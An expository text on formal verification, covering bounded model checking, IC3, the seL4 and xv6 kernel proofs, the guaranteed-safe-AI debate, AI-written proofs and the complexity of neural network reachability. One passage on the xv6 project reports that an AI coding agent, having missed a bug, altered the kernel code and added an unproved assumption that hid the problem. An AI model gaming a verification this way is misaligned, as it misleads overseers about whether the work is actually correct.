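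Bryant's theorem rules out one way of describing multiplication. Other ways may do better, but it is unclear by how much. Beame and Liew (2019) call it a notorious open problem to verify multipliers of many different designs without the effort growing exponentially with the number of bits. One approach is to use algebraic methods, which describe a circuit with polynomials. Dutertre and Könighofer (2026) list a tutorial on these methods in *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design*.

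Bryant's theorem is an obstacle to verifying neural networks with decision diagrams, because the networks consist largely of multiplications. However, the theorem concerns the product of two numbers that both vary, whereas the weights of a trained network stay the same from one input to the next. It therefore does not directly apply to an ordinary unit, which multiplies its inputs by constants. It is more relevant to the attention heads of a transformer, which multiply numbers that both depend on the input.

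### Searching a limited number of steps

The program that succeeded with the multiplier was an example of bounded model checking, a search for violations that occur within a chosen number k of steps. Biere and colleagues introduced the technique in their 1999 paper. It replaces the question "can this system ever fail?" with a single logical formula:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ B(s₁) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ))

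Here ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". I(s₀) is true if s₀ is an initial state, each T is true if the system can move from its first state to its second in one step, and each B is true if its state is forbidden. The whole formula can be true only if the system has a path of k steps that starts in an initial state and passes through a forbidden one.

With the faulty printer system and k = 2, the formula is true when s₀ = 00, s₁ = 10 and s₂ = 11, and this sequence is the counterexample. The length of the formula grows with the number of steps and the size of the circuit, but not with the number of states. For a circuit with 1,000 registers and a search of 50 steps, the states account for 51,000 true-or-false variables.

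A satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, then looks for values that make the formula true. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but solvers avoid most of the work by learning from dead ends. Suppose a formula contains four conditions:

- If x₁ is true, then x₂ is true.
- If x₁ is true, then x₃ or x₅ is true.
- If x₂ is true, then x₄ is true.
- x₃ and x₄ are not both true.

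If the solver has set x₅ to false and then sets x₁ to true, the first three conditions force x₂, x₃ and x₄ to be true, which contradicts the fourth. The solver therefore adds the condition "if x₁ is true, then x₅ is true". This condition excludes a quarter of all combinations of values, however many other variables the formula has.

Chip companies soon tested the technique against their existing tools, and Biere and colleagues surveyed the results. On 17 Intel circuits, the company's SAT-based checker solved 14 and its diagram-based checker solved 10. One circuit took the SAT-based checker 1.9 seconds and the diagram-based checker 6,189. Compaq searched for bugs in the memory system of its Alpha processor. The SAT-based checker found a bug 25 steps from the start in 85 seconds, while the diagram-based checker needed more than 17 hours. The advantage was much smaller for a bug at 144 steps,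 which took the SAT-based checker about 3 hours and the diagram-based checker about 12. Biere and colleagues report that the technique could not usually search beyond about 80 steps in a reasonable time.

Solvers have improved since then, but a search to depth k that finds no failure still proves only that the system does not fail in its first k steps. The same is true of bounded model checking on neural networks that control vehicles or other machines.

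An n-bit counter shows how little assurance that may give. It starts at zero, adds 1 at every step, and fails only when all its bits are 1, which happens after 2^n − 1 steps. The table gives the time until the failure on a chip that takes a billion steps per second.

| Bits | Steps to the failure | Time on the chip | Does a search to depth 100 find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 63 nanoseconds | Yes |
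| 7 | 127 | 127 nanoseconds | No |
| 32 | 4,294,967,295 | 4.3 seconds | No |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years | No |

For counters of seven bits or more, the search finds no violation, even though the circuit is certain to fail. The 32-bit counter is the worrying case because it would fail within seconds of being switched on, but a search to depth 100 covers only the first tenth of a microsecond.

Decision diagrams do not automatically solve this problem. A small diagram can represent the set of numbers the counter has reached after any step, but the basic procedure adds only one number per round and so needs 2^n − 1 rounds. Burch and colleagues describe a shortcut that finds the states reachable within 2 steps, then 4, then 8, and so on. The counter would need only about n rounds with this shortcut, but they say the diagrams it requires are impractically large for many other systems.

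### How many steps are enough

Every finite-state system has a completeness threshold, a number of steps such that if no violation occurs within them, none ever will. For a property like "the system never enters a forbidden state", it is enough to search as far as the reachable state farthest from the start, measured by the shortest path. That distance is 1 in the printer example and 2^n − 1 for the n-bit counter.

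Finiteness guarantees that a threshold exists, but the best general bound on it is the number of states. Finding a smaller threshold for a particular circuit means showing that every state reachable in d + 1 steps is also reachable in d steps or fewer. This requires proving that for every longer path there exists a shorter one to the same state, but a SAT solver can only determine whether something exists. Deciding statements that combine "for every" and "there exists" is PSPACE-complete, and in 1999 Biere and colleagues knew of no efficient procedure for it.

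They proposed instead using the length of the longest path that never repeats a state, which a SAT solver can calculate. This bound is always safe, since a shortest route never repeats a state, but it can be far too high. For example, if a user can set a 32-bit register to any value at any time, every state is one step away, so a search to depth 1 is enough. But the register could also go through all its values in turn, so the longest path without a repetition has more than four billion steps.

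A general bound on search depth that is polynomial in the size of the system is unlikely to exist. Biere and colleagues point out that searching to a polynomial depth is a problem in NP, while the full model-checking problem, for the temporal logic they use, is PSPACE-complete. If polynomial depth were always enough, NP and PSPACE would be equal, which few computer scientists believe. The counter is more direct evidence, because its only failure occurs at a depth exponential in its size.

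For some circuits, the threshold is small and engineers can find it from knowledge of how the circuit is built. The multiplier finishes bit i of its answer within i + 1 steps, so a search to that depth was a complete proof. The survey also describes a method by Baumgartner, Kuehlmann and Abraham that looks for familiar components in a circuit, such as memory registers and queues, and combines a bound for each into a bound for the whole circuit. Many of the designs they analysed had thresholds as low as 20.

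### Proofs that never reach the threshold

An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. If a checker finds an invariant that excludes every forbidden state, it does not need to calculate how many steps the most remote state is from the start.

Suppose a 64-bit counter starts at zero and adds 2 at each step, returning to zero when it overflows. The specification is again that its bits are never all 1. This counter is safe, because it only holds even numbers and a number whose bits are all 1 is odd. A search for violations would need 2^63 − 1 steps to prove it. Proving the invariant "the last bit is 0" takes two short checks, that zero ends in 0 and that adding 2 never changes the last bit. The same argument works for a counter of any width.

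The hard part is finding the invariant. The specification itself often fails the second check. Here, "the bits are not all 1" is true of the number two below the maximum but false one step later. The counter never reaches that odd number, but a check of a single step in isolation cannot exclude it.

A method called k-induction is meant to get around this by looking at more steps. It first checks that no violation occurs in the first k steps. It then checks that any k different permitted states in a row are followed by another permitted state. If both hold, no violation can ever occur. Ordinary induction is the case k = 1. In a finite system some value of k always works for a true property, but Bradley notes in *Understanding IC3* that this value is sometimes small and sometimes prohibitively large. For the counter that adds 2, the second check fails until k reaches 2^63, about nine billion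 billion, because the odd numbers form a cycle of their own and a path can pass through 2^63 − 1 of them before reaching the forbidden one.

Bradley's own algorithm, IC3, looks for the missing facts instead. He explains the idea with a program that starts with x = 1 and y = 1 and repeatedly replaces y with y + x and x with x + 1. The aim is to prove that y is always at least 1. Induction on this claim alone fails, and a solver can report a state in which it fails, such as x = −1 and y = 1, which would make y zero at the next step. The condition "x is at least 0" excludes this state and is easy to prove by induction. Once it is proved, the induction for y also succeeds. The variables are whole numbers with no upper limit, so the proof does not depend on finiteness.

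IC3 automates this for circuits. It keeps a series of sets. Set k contains every state reachable within k steps, and usually many others that IC3 has not yet ruled out. If a forbidden state is in set k, a SAT solver checks whether any state in set k − 1 leads to it in one step.

If none does, the forbidden state is unreachable within k steps and IC3 removes it from the set. IC3 also tries to remove many similar states at once, by dropping details of the state one by one and keeping only those the argument depends on. If just 3 bits of a 100-bit state matter, IC3 removes 2^97 states together.

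If some state leads to the forbidden one, IC3 tries to rule out that earlier state in the same way, one set further back. A chain of such states that reaches back to an initial state is a real counterexample. If two neighbouring sets become identical, no step leads out of them, so they describe an invariant and the property is proved. IC3 never writes out a long path as one formula, hence the title of Bradley's original paper, *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling*.

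In *Efficient Implementation of Property Directed Reachability*, Een, Mishchenko and Brayton gave the method its other name, PDR, and tried to understand why it works so well. Bradley's program had come third in the 2010 hardware model checking competition, narrowly behind two mature systems that combined several methods. Een and colleagues' version spends about 80% of its running time dropping unnecessary details. Without that step, the algorithm would derive only facts that exclude few states.

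They also prove that the algorithm always finishes, because a circuit has finitely many states. For n registers, the proof allows up to 2^n sets of up to 2^n conditions each. They add that this limit is too large to explain the algorithm's success on real circuits. Minsky's warning about arguments from finiteness thus applies to one of the most successful algorithms in the field.

### What chip makers can prove

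The best-known example of why hardware needs verification is a mistake in Intel's Pentium processor, which became public in 1994. The processor used a lookup table for division, and five of the table's entries were missing. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions gave a wrong result. Testers would have needed about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, and they could not have tried every pair of 64-bit numbers. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million.

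According to Biere and colleagues, Intel invested significantly in model checking after the bug. For the Core i7 processor, its engineers later used formal verification as the main way to check the part of the chip that carries out arithmetic and other basic operations. They gave up conventional coverage-driven testing for that part. Verifying this one component took about twenty person-years.

The survey describes model checkers mainly as tools that engineers use, alongside testing and simulation, to find errors. Companies do not typically use them for such complete proofs. Even the most advanced checkers then available could not verify every desired property of a design in a reasonable time. A successful proof also covers only the properties in the specification, and no tool can confirm that the specification captures what the designers meant.

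*Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports results for 16 entries from 11 teams in the most recent competition. Each program had one hour per task on a machine with 16 processor cores and 120 gigabytes of memory. In the main category for circuits described bit by bit, the winner was rIC3, which is built around IC3. It solved 274 of 330 tasks, proving the property in 175 cases and finding a violation in 99.

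| Category | Tasks | Solved by the best program |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states, circuit described bit by bit | 330 | 274 |
| Forbidden states, circuit described in whole numbers | 330 | 267 |
| Forbidden states, whole numbers and memory arrays | 310 | 165 |
| Events that must eventually happen | 264 | 220 |

In the two bit-level categories, 86 of the 594 tasks were not solved by any program. In the categories that use whole numbers, 171 of 640 remained unsolved, and circuits with memory arrays were the hardest for the best program. These rates probably understate the tools' performance on everyday designs, because the organisers removed every task that all the programs could solve within ten seconds. They also limited the number of tasks from any one source. Still, every task concerns a finite-state system with a precise specification, so an exhaustive search would in principle solve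 all of them.

Since 2024, the organisers have required a certificate for each proof in the main bit-level category. A separate, simpler program can check the certificate, so users need not trust the model checker itself. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues found in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* that the certificates were compact and took little extra effort to verify. In 2025, the bit-level model checkers spent 900 hours looking for answers, while checking their certificates and counterexamples took 33 hours. Of the 992 certificates for proofs, 9 were incorrect.

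## The seL4 kernel: a proof that does not count states

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware. It allocates memory to programs and controls which one runs next, so a mistake in the kernel can undermine everything else on the computer. A kernel has far too many states to search exhaustively, but in 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof covering every state that seL4, a practical kernel, can reach after startup.

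seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel kept small by moving jobs such as controlling devices into ordinary programs. It had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the C code always behaves as a shorter, more abstract specification allows. The kernel therefore never crashes, never uses an invalid pointer and always finishes a request from a program. The proof holds whatever programs do with the memory and permissions they have, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

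Klein and colleagues wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. People supply the steps of the argument, and the software checks that each one follows. The proof has 200,000 lines, which Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, estimates would fill roughly 3,500 printed pages. It took about 20 person-years, with 9 spent on general tools and 11 on work specific to seL4. Designing and programming the kernel had taken only 2.2 person-years.

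Before the team began its main verification of the C code, student projects and an adaptation to another processor had exposed 16 defects. The verification found 144 more, mostly typos, misreadings of the specification and changes that someone had forgotten to carry over.

### From a specification to C code

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel, which differ in how much they leave unspecified. One example is the scheduler, which chooses which thread (a running program, or part of one) runs next.

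| Description | Lines in Isabelle | How it chooses the next thread |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | Any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread |
| Executable specification | 13,000 | The first ready thread, searching from the highest priority down |
| C code | 15,000 | The same search, carried out with pointers and linked lists |

A detailed description refines an abstract one if the abstract one allows everything that the detailed system can do. To prove this, the team defined a relation R that links detailed states to abstract ones. For example, R might link a state that contains a list of threads to a state that contains a plain set of the same threads. They then showed, for all linked states s and σ:

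If the detailed system can step from s to s′, the abstract system can step from σ to some σ′ such that R(s′, σ′) holds.

If the two systems start in linked states, they therefore stay linked however long they run. In the scheduler, the detailed search discards any thread that is not ready, so the abstract specification allows the thread it picks. If the search finds no ready thread, the kernel switches to the idle thread, which the specification also allows.

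The team proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. Anyone who wants to prove something further about the kernel can then often work with the 4,900-line abstract specification instead of the C code.

### An invariant about the idle thread

Refinement only works if the kernel's data are well formed, because a corrupted pointer could make the C code do anything. The team therefore had to prove more than 150 invariants, and establishing them took 80% of the effort in the first refinement. People had to think of these invariants, whereas algorithms like IC3 find invariants for circuits automatically.

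One of the simplest invariants is that the idle thread, which runs when no other thread needs the processor, is always in the state "idle" and no other thread ever is. The proof has to cover every kernel call. A call that changes no thread's state cannot break the invariant. If a call suspends a thread, the proof must show that the new state is not "idle" and that the suspended thread is not the idle thread. Showing this may require another invariant, for example that no program ever has permission to control the idle thread. Most of the 150 invariants are connected in this way.

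The argument is the same for ten threads or ten million, and it does not use the size of the memory. Klein and colleagues note that interactive proof, unlike model checking, is not restricted to finite state spaces small enough to search. Finiteness mostly gave the team extra work, because hardware stores numbers in a fixed number of bits, and they made 34 changes to the specifications to include such limits. Knowing that the machine was finite would not have shown that kernel calls always finish, since a finite machine can loop forever.

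Limited memory occasionally helps in a proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used in teaching. When xv6 loads a program, the program's file specifies which memory addresses it needs. A malicious file could specify addresses so high that they overlap a page the kernel has reserved, which would make the kernel shut down. The overlap can't happen, because xv6 would first have to supply physical memory for all the pages below, and the computer doesn't have that much. This step relies on an upper limit on memory, but it doesn't count configurations.

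### What the proof takes for granted

In their 2009 proof, Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code and hardware were correct. They also left out the 1,200 lines of boot code that prepare the kernel for its first call. This is a significant gap because the boot code has to make all the invariants true initially.

For some processors, an automatic tool now checks the compiled program against the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that remain. For example, devices that access memory directly must not overwrite the kernel. Another proof, of confidentiality, shows that programs cannot learn each other's secrets without permission, but it does not cover secrets leaked through the timing of operations. None of the proofs apply if a cosmic ray changes a bit in memory.

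The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009, but people have found small defects in parts the proof doesn't cover. These were in the boot code, the assumptions about hardware and compilers, and unverified versions for several processor cores. Extending the proofs is slow. Proofcraft (2026), a company that develops them, finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors only in August 2026.

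### What carries over to a trained network

A trained network lacks most of what made this proof possible. The kernel's designers wrote an abstract specification and an intermediate design, and divided the code into functions whose jobs they could state separately. Training produces a network's weights without any such documents. The designers also built many of the invariants into the kernel, such as the rule that if one object refers to another, there is always a way back from the second to the first. For a network, someone would have to discover such regularities after training, as Gross and colleagues did for transformers that pick the largest of four numbers.

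A proof is also hard to maintain when the system changes. The seL4 team once added a feature that affected less than 5% of the code, and repairing the proof took about a person-year because the feature broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on. Further training can change every weight in a neural network at once.

Even if we completely understood the weights, it would still be difficult to specify precisely what the system should do. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say their proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification is a third as long as the code and much easier to reason about. The seL4 project still warns that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

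A similar document for a language model is hard to imagine, because whether a letter helps someone commit fraud depends on who sends it and whether its contents are true. Developers could train a second network to recognise fraudulent letters and use it as the specification. A proof would then show that the model never writes a letter the second network rejects, but it would not rule out fraudulent letters that the second network misses.

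The method is more promising for the ordinary software around a network. The seL4 proof holds however programs behave, so it also covers a program that runs a neural network, even if nobody understands the weights. The kernel will stop that program from changing data it has no permission to change. The proof's assumptions still matter, though, because large networks usually run on graphics processors, which can access memory directly.

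The xv6 proof shows a limit of this kind of containment. Users can run an unverified program in a sandbox that blocks it from opening files, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that the kernel stays intact. But the program can still write to the screen, so it could deceive the user with a fake command prompt. The theorem therefore allows any output until the computer restarts.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

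Some researchers want proofs to cover much more than software. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable advanced AI, and applied the idea to physical equipment such as DNA synthesisers. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general scheme that combines a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes in that model, and a verifier that proves either that the AI system meets the specification or that the risk of a violation stays below a set limit.

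Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world well enough to get similar guarantees about it. For example, engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson argued that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body, with about 36 trillion cells, for years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. Even with a perfect model, users would need to confirm that their machine matched the one in the proof.

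Omohundro replied that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones to be verifiable. Engineering disciplines already have formal models and design rules for safety. An untrusted AI system could supply a design with a proof, and a simple trusted program could check the proof before anyone used the design. Another defence was that the proposals concern narrower questions than Dickson suggested, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can make certain pathogens.

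The history of seL4 supports Omohundro on the value of design. Its developers made the proof easier by giving up some features of C, keeping interrupts mostly switched off while the kernel runs, and verifying it for a single processor core. But a narrower specification for a DNA synthesiser is easier to prove because it leaves out most of the biology. Engineers could plausibly verify software that checks orders against a list of known pathogens, as they did with seL4, but a dangerous sequence missing from the list would still get through. Dickson has the stronger case on open-ended harms to people, since a proof can't be more reliable than the model of biology or human behaviour it uses.

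### Proofs written by AI systems

Omohundro also mentioned a forecast that AI systems would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and expected this to transform verification. That expectation is turning out to be largely right for software. Language models can write proofs by trial and error, because a proof assistant rejects wrong steps.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on theorems from the seL4 proof. A small language model suggests the next step, Isabelle tries it, and other tools discard any resulting claim for which they find a counterexample. The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems, whereas an earlier one had proved 88 out of 1,077, or about 8%. It did worse on theorems with longer proofs, and those it proved accounted for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. People had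 already written all the theorem statements. According to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now outperform specialised systems of this kind.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich used such agents to verify xv6, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The project took 102 days and produced 1.6 million lines of proof. Unlike the original seL4 proof, this one covers the boot code, the compiled program and several processor cores running at once. One of its theorems is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few permitted error messages. A system that never printed anything would also satisfy this theorem, so they ran xv6 to check that it does respond.

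The agents were good at filling in proofs but bad at finding the right concepts. For the file system, they described everything in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, which made the specifications too complicated to use. They could finish only after the researchers made them introduce abstract files and directories. They also needed help with invariants for code that runs on several cores. In one case, an agent failed to notice a bug, then changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption that hid the problem. The researchers' instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

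The largest project so far is a collaboration between Anthropic and the company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs show that the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They cover all inputs under 64 megabytes, more than 2^500,000,000 in total. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude also found hundreds of bugs.

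Nobody can read that many lines of proof, so trust in the proof depends on the program that checks it. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding flaws in such programs, including the checker of the proof assistant Lean. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, one of which Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy supervision by a human expert.

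AI systems have thus greatly reduced the human effort needed for proof, the most laborious part of software verification. In the seL4 project, the proof specific to the kernel took 11 person-years, while writing the abstract specification took about four person-months. Anthropic and Theorem spent even less human effort on specifications, because they automatically converted existing tests that try to make the libraries crash into specifications. Language model developers also have many tests, but passing them is evidence of good behaviour only on the examples they contain. There is no agreed rule, like "the program must not crash", that would turn those examples into a specification for every possible conversation.

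## A logic puzzle written as a neural network: how hard verification is

Some properties of a neural network are easy to state precisely. For example, an engineer might require a braking network to output at least 0.5 whenever the measured distance to an obstacle is below ten metres. Deciding whether any input violates this requirement is called the reachability problem, and most neural network verifiers are built to solve it.

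The name comes from model checking. The hardware counter was hard to check because its only failure lay exponentially many steps from the start, but a network that is a plain stack of layers always finishes after the same number of steps. Sälzer and Lange (2021) point out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that the difficulty for such networks comes from the range of possible values.

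One way to show that verification is hard in general is to encode in a network any puzzle of a kind already known to be hard. Guy Katz and colleagues published such an encoding in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange later corrected errors in the encoding.

### From a puzzle to a network

In a 3-SAT puzzle, every variable is either true or false. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each of which names three variables, some with "not" in front, and at least one of the three must hold. This example has four variables and three clauses:

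(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d)

Setting a to true and the other variables to false solves the puzzle. Setting both a and c to true and the others to false violates the second clause. Four variables have only 16 combinations of true and false, but 300 variables have about 2 × 10^90. 3-SAT is NP-complete, like the more general problem that SAT solvers work on.

To turn the puzzle into a network, write true as 1 and false as 0. Four small components are enough.

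| Component | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not | 1 − x | Swaps 0 and 1 |
| Or | 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z) | 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 if all three are 0 |
| And | The sum of all the clause values | Equals the number of clauses only if every clause holds |
| Zero-or-one test | max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½ | 0 only if x is 0 or 1 |

With a = 1 and the rest 0, the second clause receives the values of "not a", "b" and "not c", which are 0, 0 and 1. These add up to 1, so the clause's value is 1 − max(0, 0) = 1. The other two clauses also have the value 1, so the total is 3. If c is 1 as well, the second clause receives three zeros, so its value is 1 − max(0, 1) = 0 and the total is 2.

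The last component is necessary because a network also accepts fractions, which can make an unsolvable puzzle appear solved. For example, three variables can form eight clauses, from "a or b or c" to "not a or not b or not c". Every way of making the variables true or false breaks exactly one of these clauses, so a puzzle containing all eight has no solution. But if a, b and c are all ½, the inputs to each clause add up to 1.5, and all eight clauses have the value 1.

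Any list of linear inequalities that allows both 0 and 1 also allows every value in between. To detect those values, the network applies the zero-or-one test to each variable and returns the results as extra outputs. For x = ½ the test gives −½, which shows that x is neither 0 nor 1.

The complete network for the four-variable puzzle has 11 ReLUs, one for each clause and two for each variable. The reachability question is whether some input makes the total equal 3 and all four tests equal 0. Such an input exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and any such input is itself a solution.

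A program can translate a puzzle with n variables and m clauses into a network with 2n + m ReLUs almost as fast as it can read the puzzle. A fast algorithm for reachability would therefore give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT and, through it, for every problem in NP. Computer scientists call a problem with this property NP-hard.

The main error in the original construction was in the zero-or-one test. Katz and colleagues used max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x + ε − 1), where ε is a small tolerance, and meant this to stay between 0 and ε only when x was within ε of 0 or 1. But every number from 0 to 1 passes. With ε = 0.1 and x = ½, for example, both terms are 0. They repaired this slightly differently in an extended version of their paper.

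### One layer is enough

It would be natural to suspect that only deep or unusual networks are hard. Sälzer and Lange ruled this out by fitting the whole puzzle into a single layer of ReLUs with one output. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes

y = Σ [max(0, ½ − xᵢ) + max(0, xᵢ − ½)] − Σ max(0, 1 − sⱼ),

where the first sum runs over the variables, the second runs over the clauses, and sⱼ is the sum of the three values that clause j receives. Each variable adds ½ if it is 0 or 1, and less if it is a fraction. Each broken clause subtracts something. With n variables, the output can never exceed n/2, and it reaches n/2 only at a solution. For the four-variable puzzle, that maximum is 2.

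| a, b, c, d | From the variables | From the clauses | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| ½, ½, ½, ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The problem remains NP-hard even if all weights and constants are limited to three values, namely 0, any one positive number and any one negative number.

These networks can also be used to look for bugs in verifiers, because their designer can know the right answer in advance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 that Edoardo Manino built for this purpose. Half come from random 3-SAT puzzles with a solution and half from puzzles without one. The largest possible case, with 100 variables and 500 clauses, needs only 700 ReLUs.

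### Guessing which ReLUs are active

NP-hardness sets a lower limit on the difficulty of reachability. To show that reachability is no harder than the other problems in NP, we also need quickly checkable evidence for a "yes" answer. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as this evidence, since anyone can run the network on it. But an input can be a real number with endlessly many digits, and they did not show that an input short enough to write down always exists.

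Sälzer and Lange used different evidence, a list of which ReLUs are active. A ReLU is active if it passes its sum on and inactive if it outputs 0. Once the list is fixed, every output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The list also requires each ReLU's sum to be at least 0 if the ReLU is active and at most 0 if it is inactive. Together with the specification, these conditions form a linear program, a system of linear equations and inequalities. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time.

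A small network that appears in Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, is suitable for trying this by hand. It has two inputs and three ReLUs:

h₁ = max(0, 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂)

h₂ = max(0, −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂)

h₃ = max(0, 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)

output = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07

The network returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, so it seems to return roughly the larger number. Suppose the specification requires the output to be within 0.1 of the larger input whenever both inputs are between 0 and 10. The sum in h₁ is never negative in this range, so we can treat h₁ as always active. That leaves four possible lists for h₂ and h₃. The list in which both are inactive is only possible when both inputs are 0, where the output is 0.07, and the other three lists cover the remaining inputs.

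| h₂ | h₃ | Inputs covered | Output | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | x₁ at most x₂ | −0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂ + 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Active | Active | x₁ between x₂ and 11.3x₂ | 0.9943x₁ − 0.0019x₂ + 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Inactive | Active | x₁ at least 11.3x₂ | 1.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ + 0.07 | 0.853 |

The network violates the specification, since it returns 10.853 for the inputs 10 and 0. The last row covers only about 4% of the possible inputs, so a handful of random tests could easily have missed it.

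Each row covers infinitely many inputs in one calculation, so the method decides the question even for real numbers of unlimited precision. It works because each ReLU consists of two straight pieces, and it does not rely on a computer's memory being finite.

However, a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n lists. For 20 ReLUs that is about a million linear programs, which is manageable, but for 300 it is about 2 × 10^90. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the number of ReLUs is what makes the problem hard. If that number stays below a fixed limit, reachability is solvable in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

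*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) expands the proof to cover any unit whose function consists of straight pieces. It also closes the gap in the original argument. If a linear program with fractions as coefficients has a solution, it has one in reasonably short fractions, so whenever a violation exists, at least one violating input is short enough to check. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a network that repeatedly takes its own output as its next input. With L layers of at most w ReLUs each, T rounds need a list of at most w × L × T entries.

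Reachability is thus NP-hard and in NP, which makes it NP-complete. One input is enough to show that a network is unsafe, but a proof of safety has to rule out every list. Most specialists believe that for some families of safe networks, even the shortest proofs grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the network, though nobody has proved this either.

### Do finite-width numbers help?

So far the inputs have been real numbers, of which there are infinitely many. But computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, and a quantised network may use as few as eight. Someone who relies on the argument from finiteness might hope this makes verification easier.

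Verification is still NP-hard when the network's numbers are quantised, according to Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*. The components of the puzzle network use only simple numbers like ½ and 1, which even very short formats can store exactly. The format also needs enough bits to count the clauses, but ten bits are enough for a thousand clauses. The translation from 3-SAT therefore works as before.

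Restricting numbers to separate values can turn an easy problem into a hard one. Suppose a lorry must carry exactly 1,000 kilograms, chosen from a long list of crates of different weights. If the workers may split a crate, they can load until they reach that weight, but if they must take each crate whole, choosing the crates is NP-complete. Alsmann and colleagues make the same comparison for linear programs, which are solvable in polynomial time over the real numbers but become NP-complete when some variables must be whole numbers.

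Finite bit width simplifies the proof that the problem is in NP. An input to a quantised network has a limited length, so it can serve as the evidence without a list of active ReLUs, but someone still has to find that input.

Alsmann and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of specification. A linear specification consists of inequalities such as 2y₁ − y₂ ≤ 3. A bit-vector specification can refer to individual bits of a number, so it can require, for example, that two outputs differ in every bit. They also distinguish problems where the network already comes in a finite-width format from problems that give a network with exact weights and separately state the width to run it with, such as 16 bits.

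| Arithmetic | Linear specifications | Bit-vector specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | NP-complete | – |
| Network already in a finite-width format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Separate width, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate width, floating-point with a fixed exponent length | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate width, any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact class unknown |

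Fixed-point numbers have a set number of binary digits after the point. Floating-point numbers also have an exponent, as in 1.5 × 10^9.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved the PSPACE-hardness result in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020). They presented it as the first theoretical sign that quantised networks are harder to verify than idealised networks that use real numbers. Many readers took it to mean that quantisation alone raises the problem from NP-complete to PSPACE-complete.

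Alsmann and colleagues correct this reading on two points. Henzinger and colleagues had proved only a lower bound, so PSPACE-completeness did not follow. They had also switched to richer, bit-vector specifications, and Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase in complexity to that switch. The table suggests that the increase also requires a separately stated width, because bit-vector specifications cause no increase when the network is already in a finite-width format.

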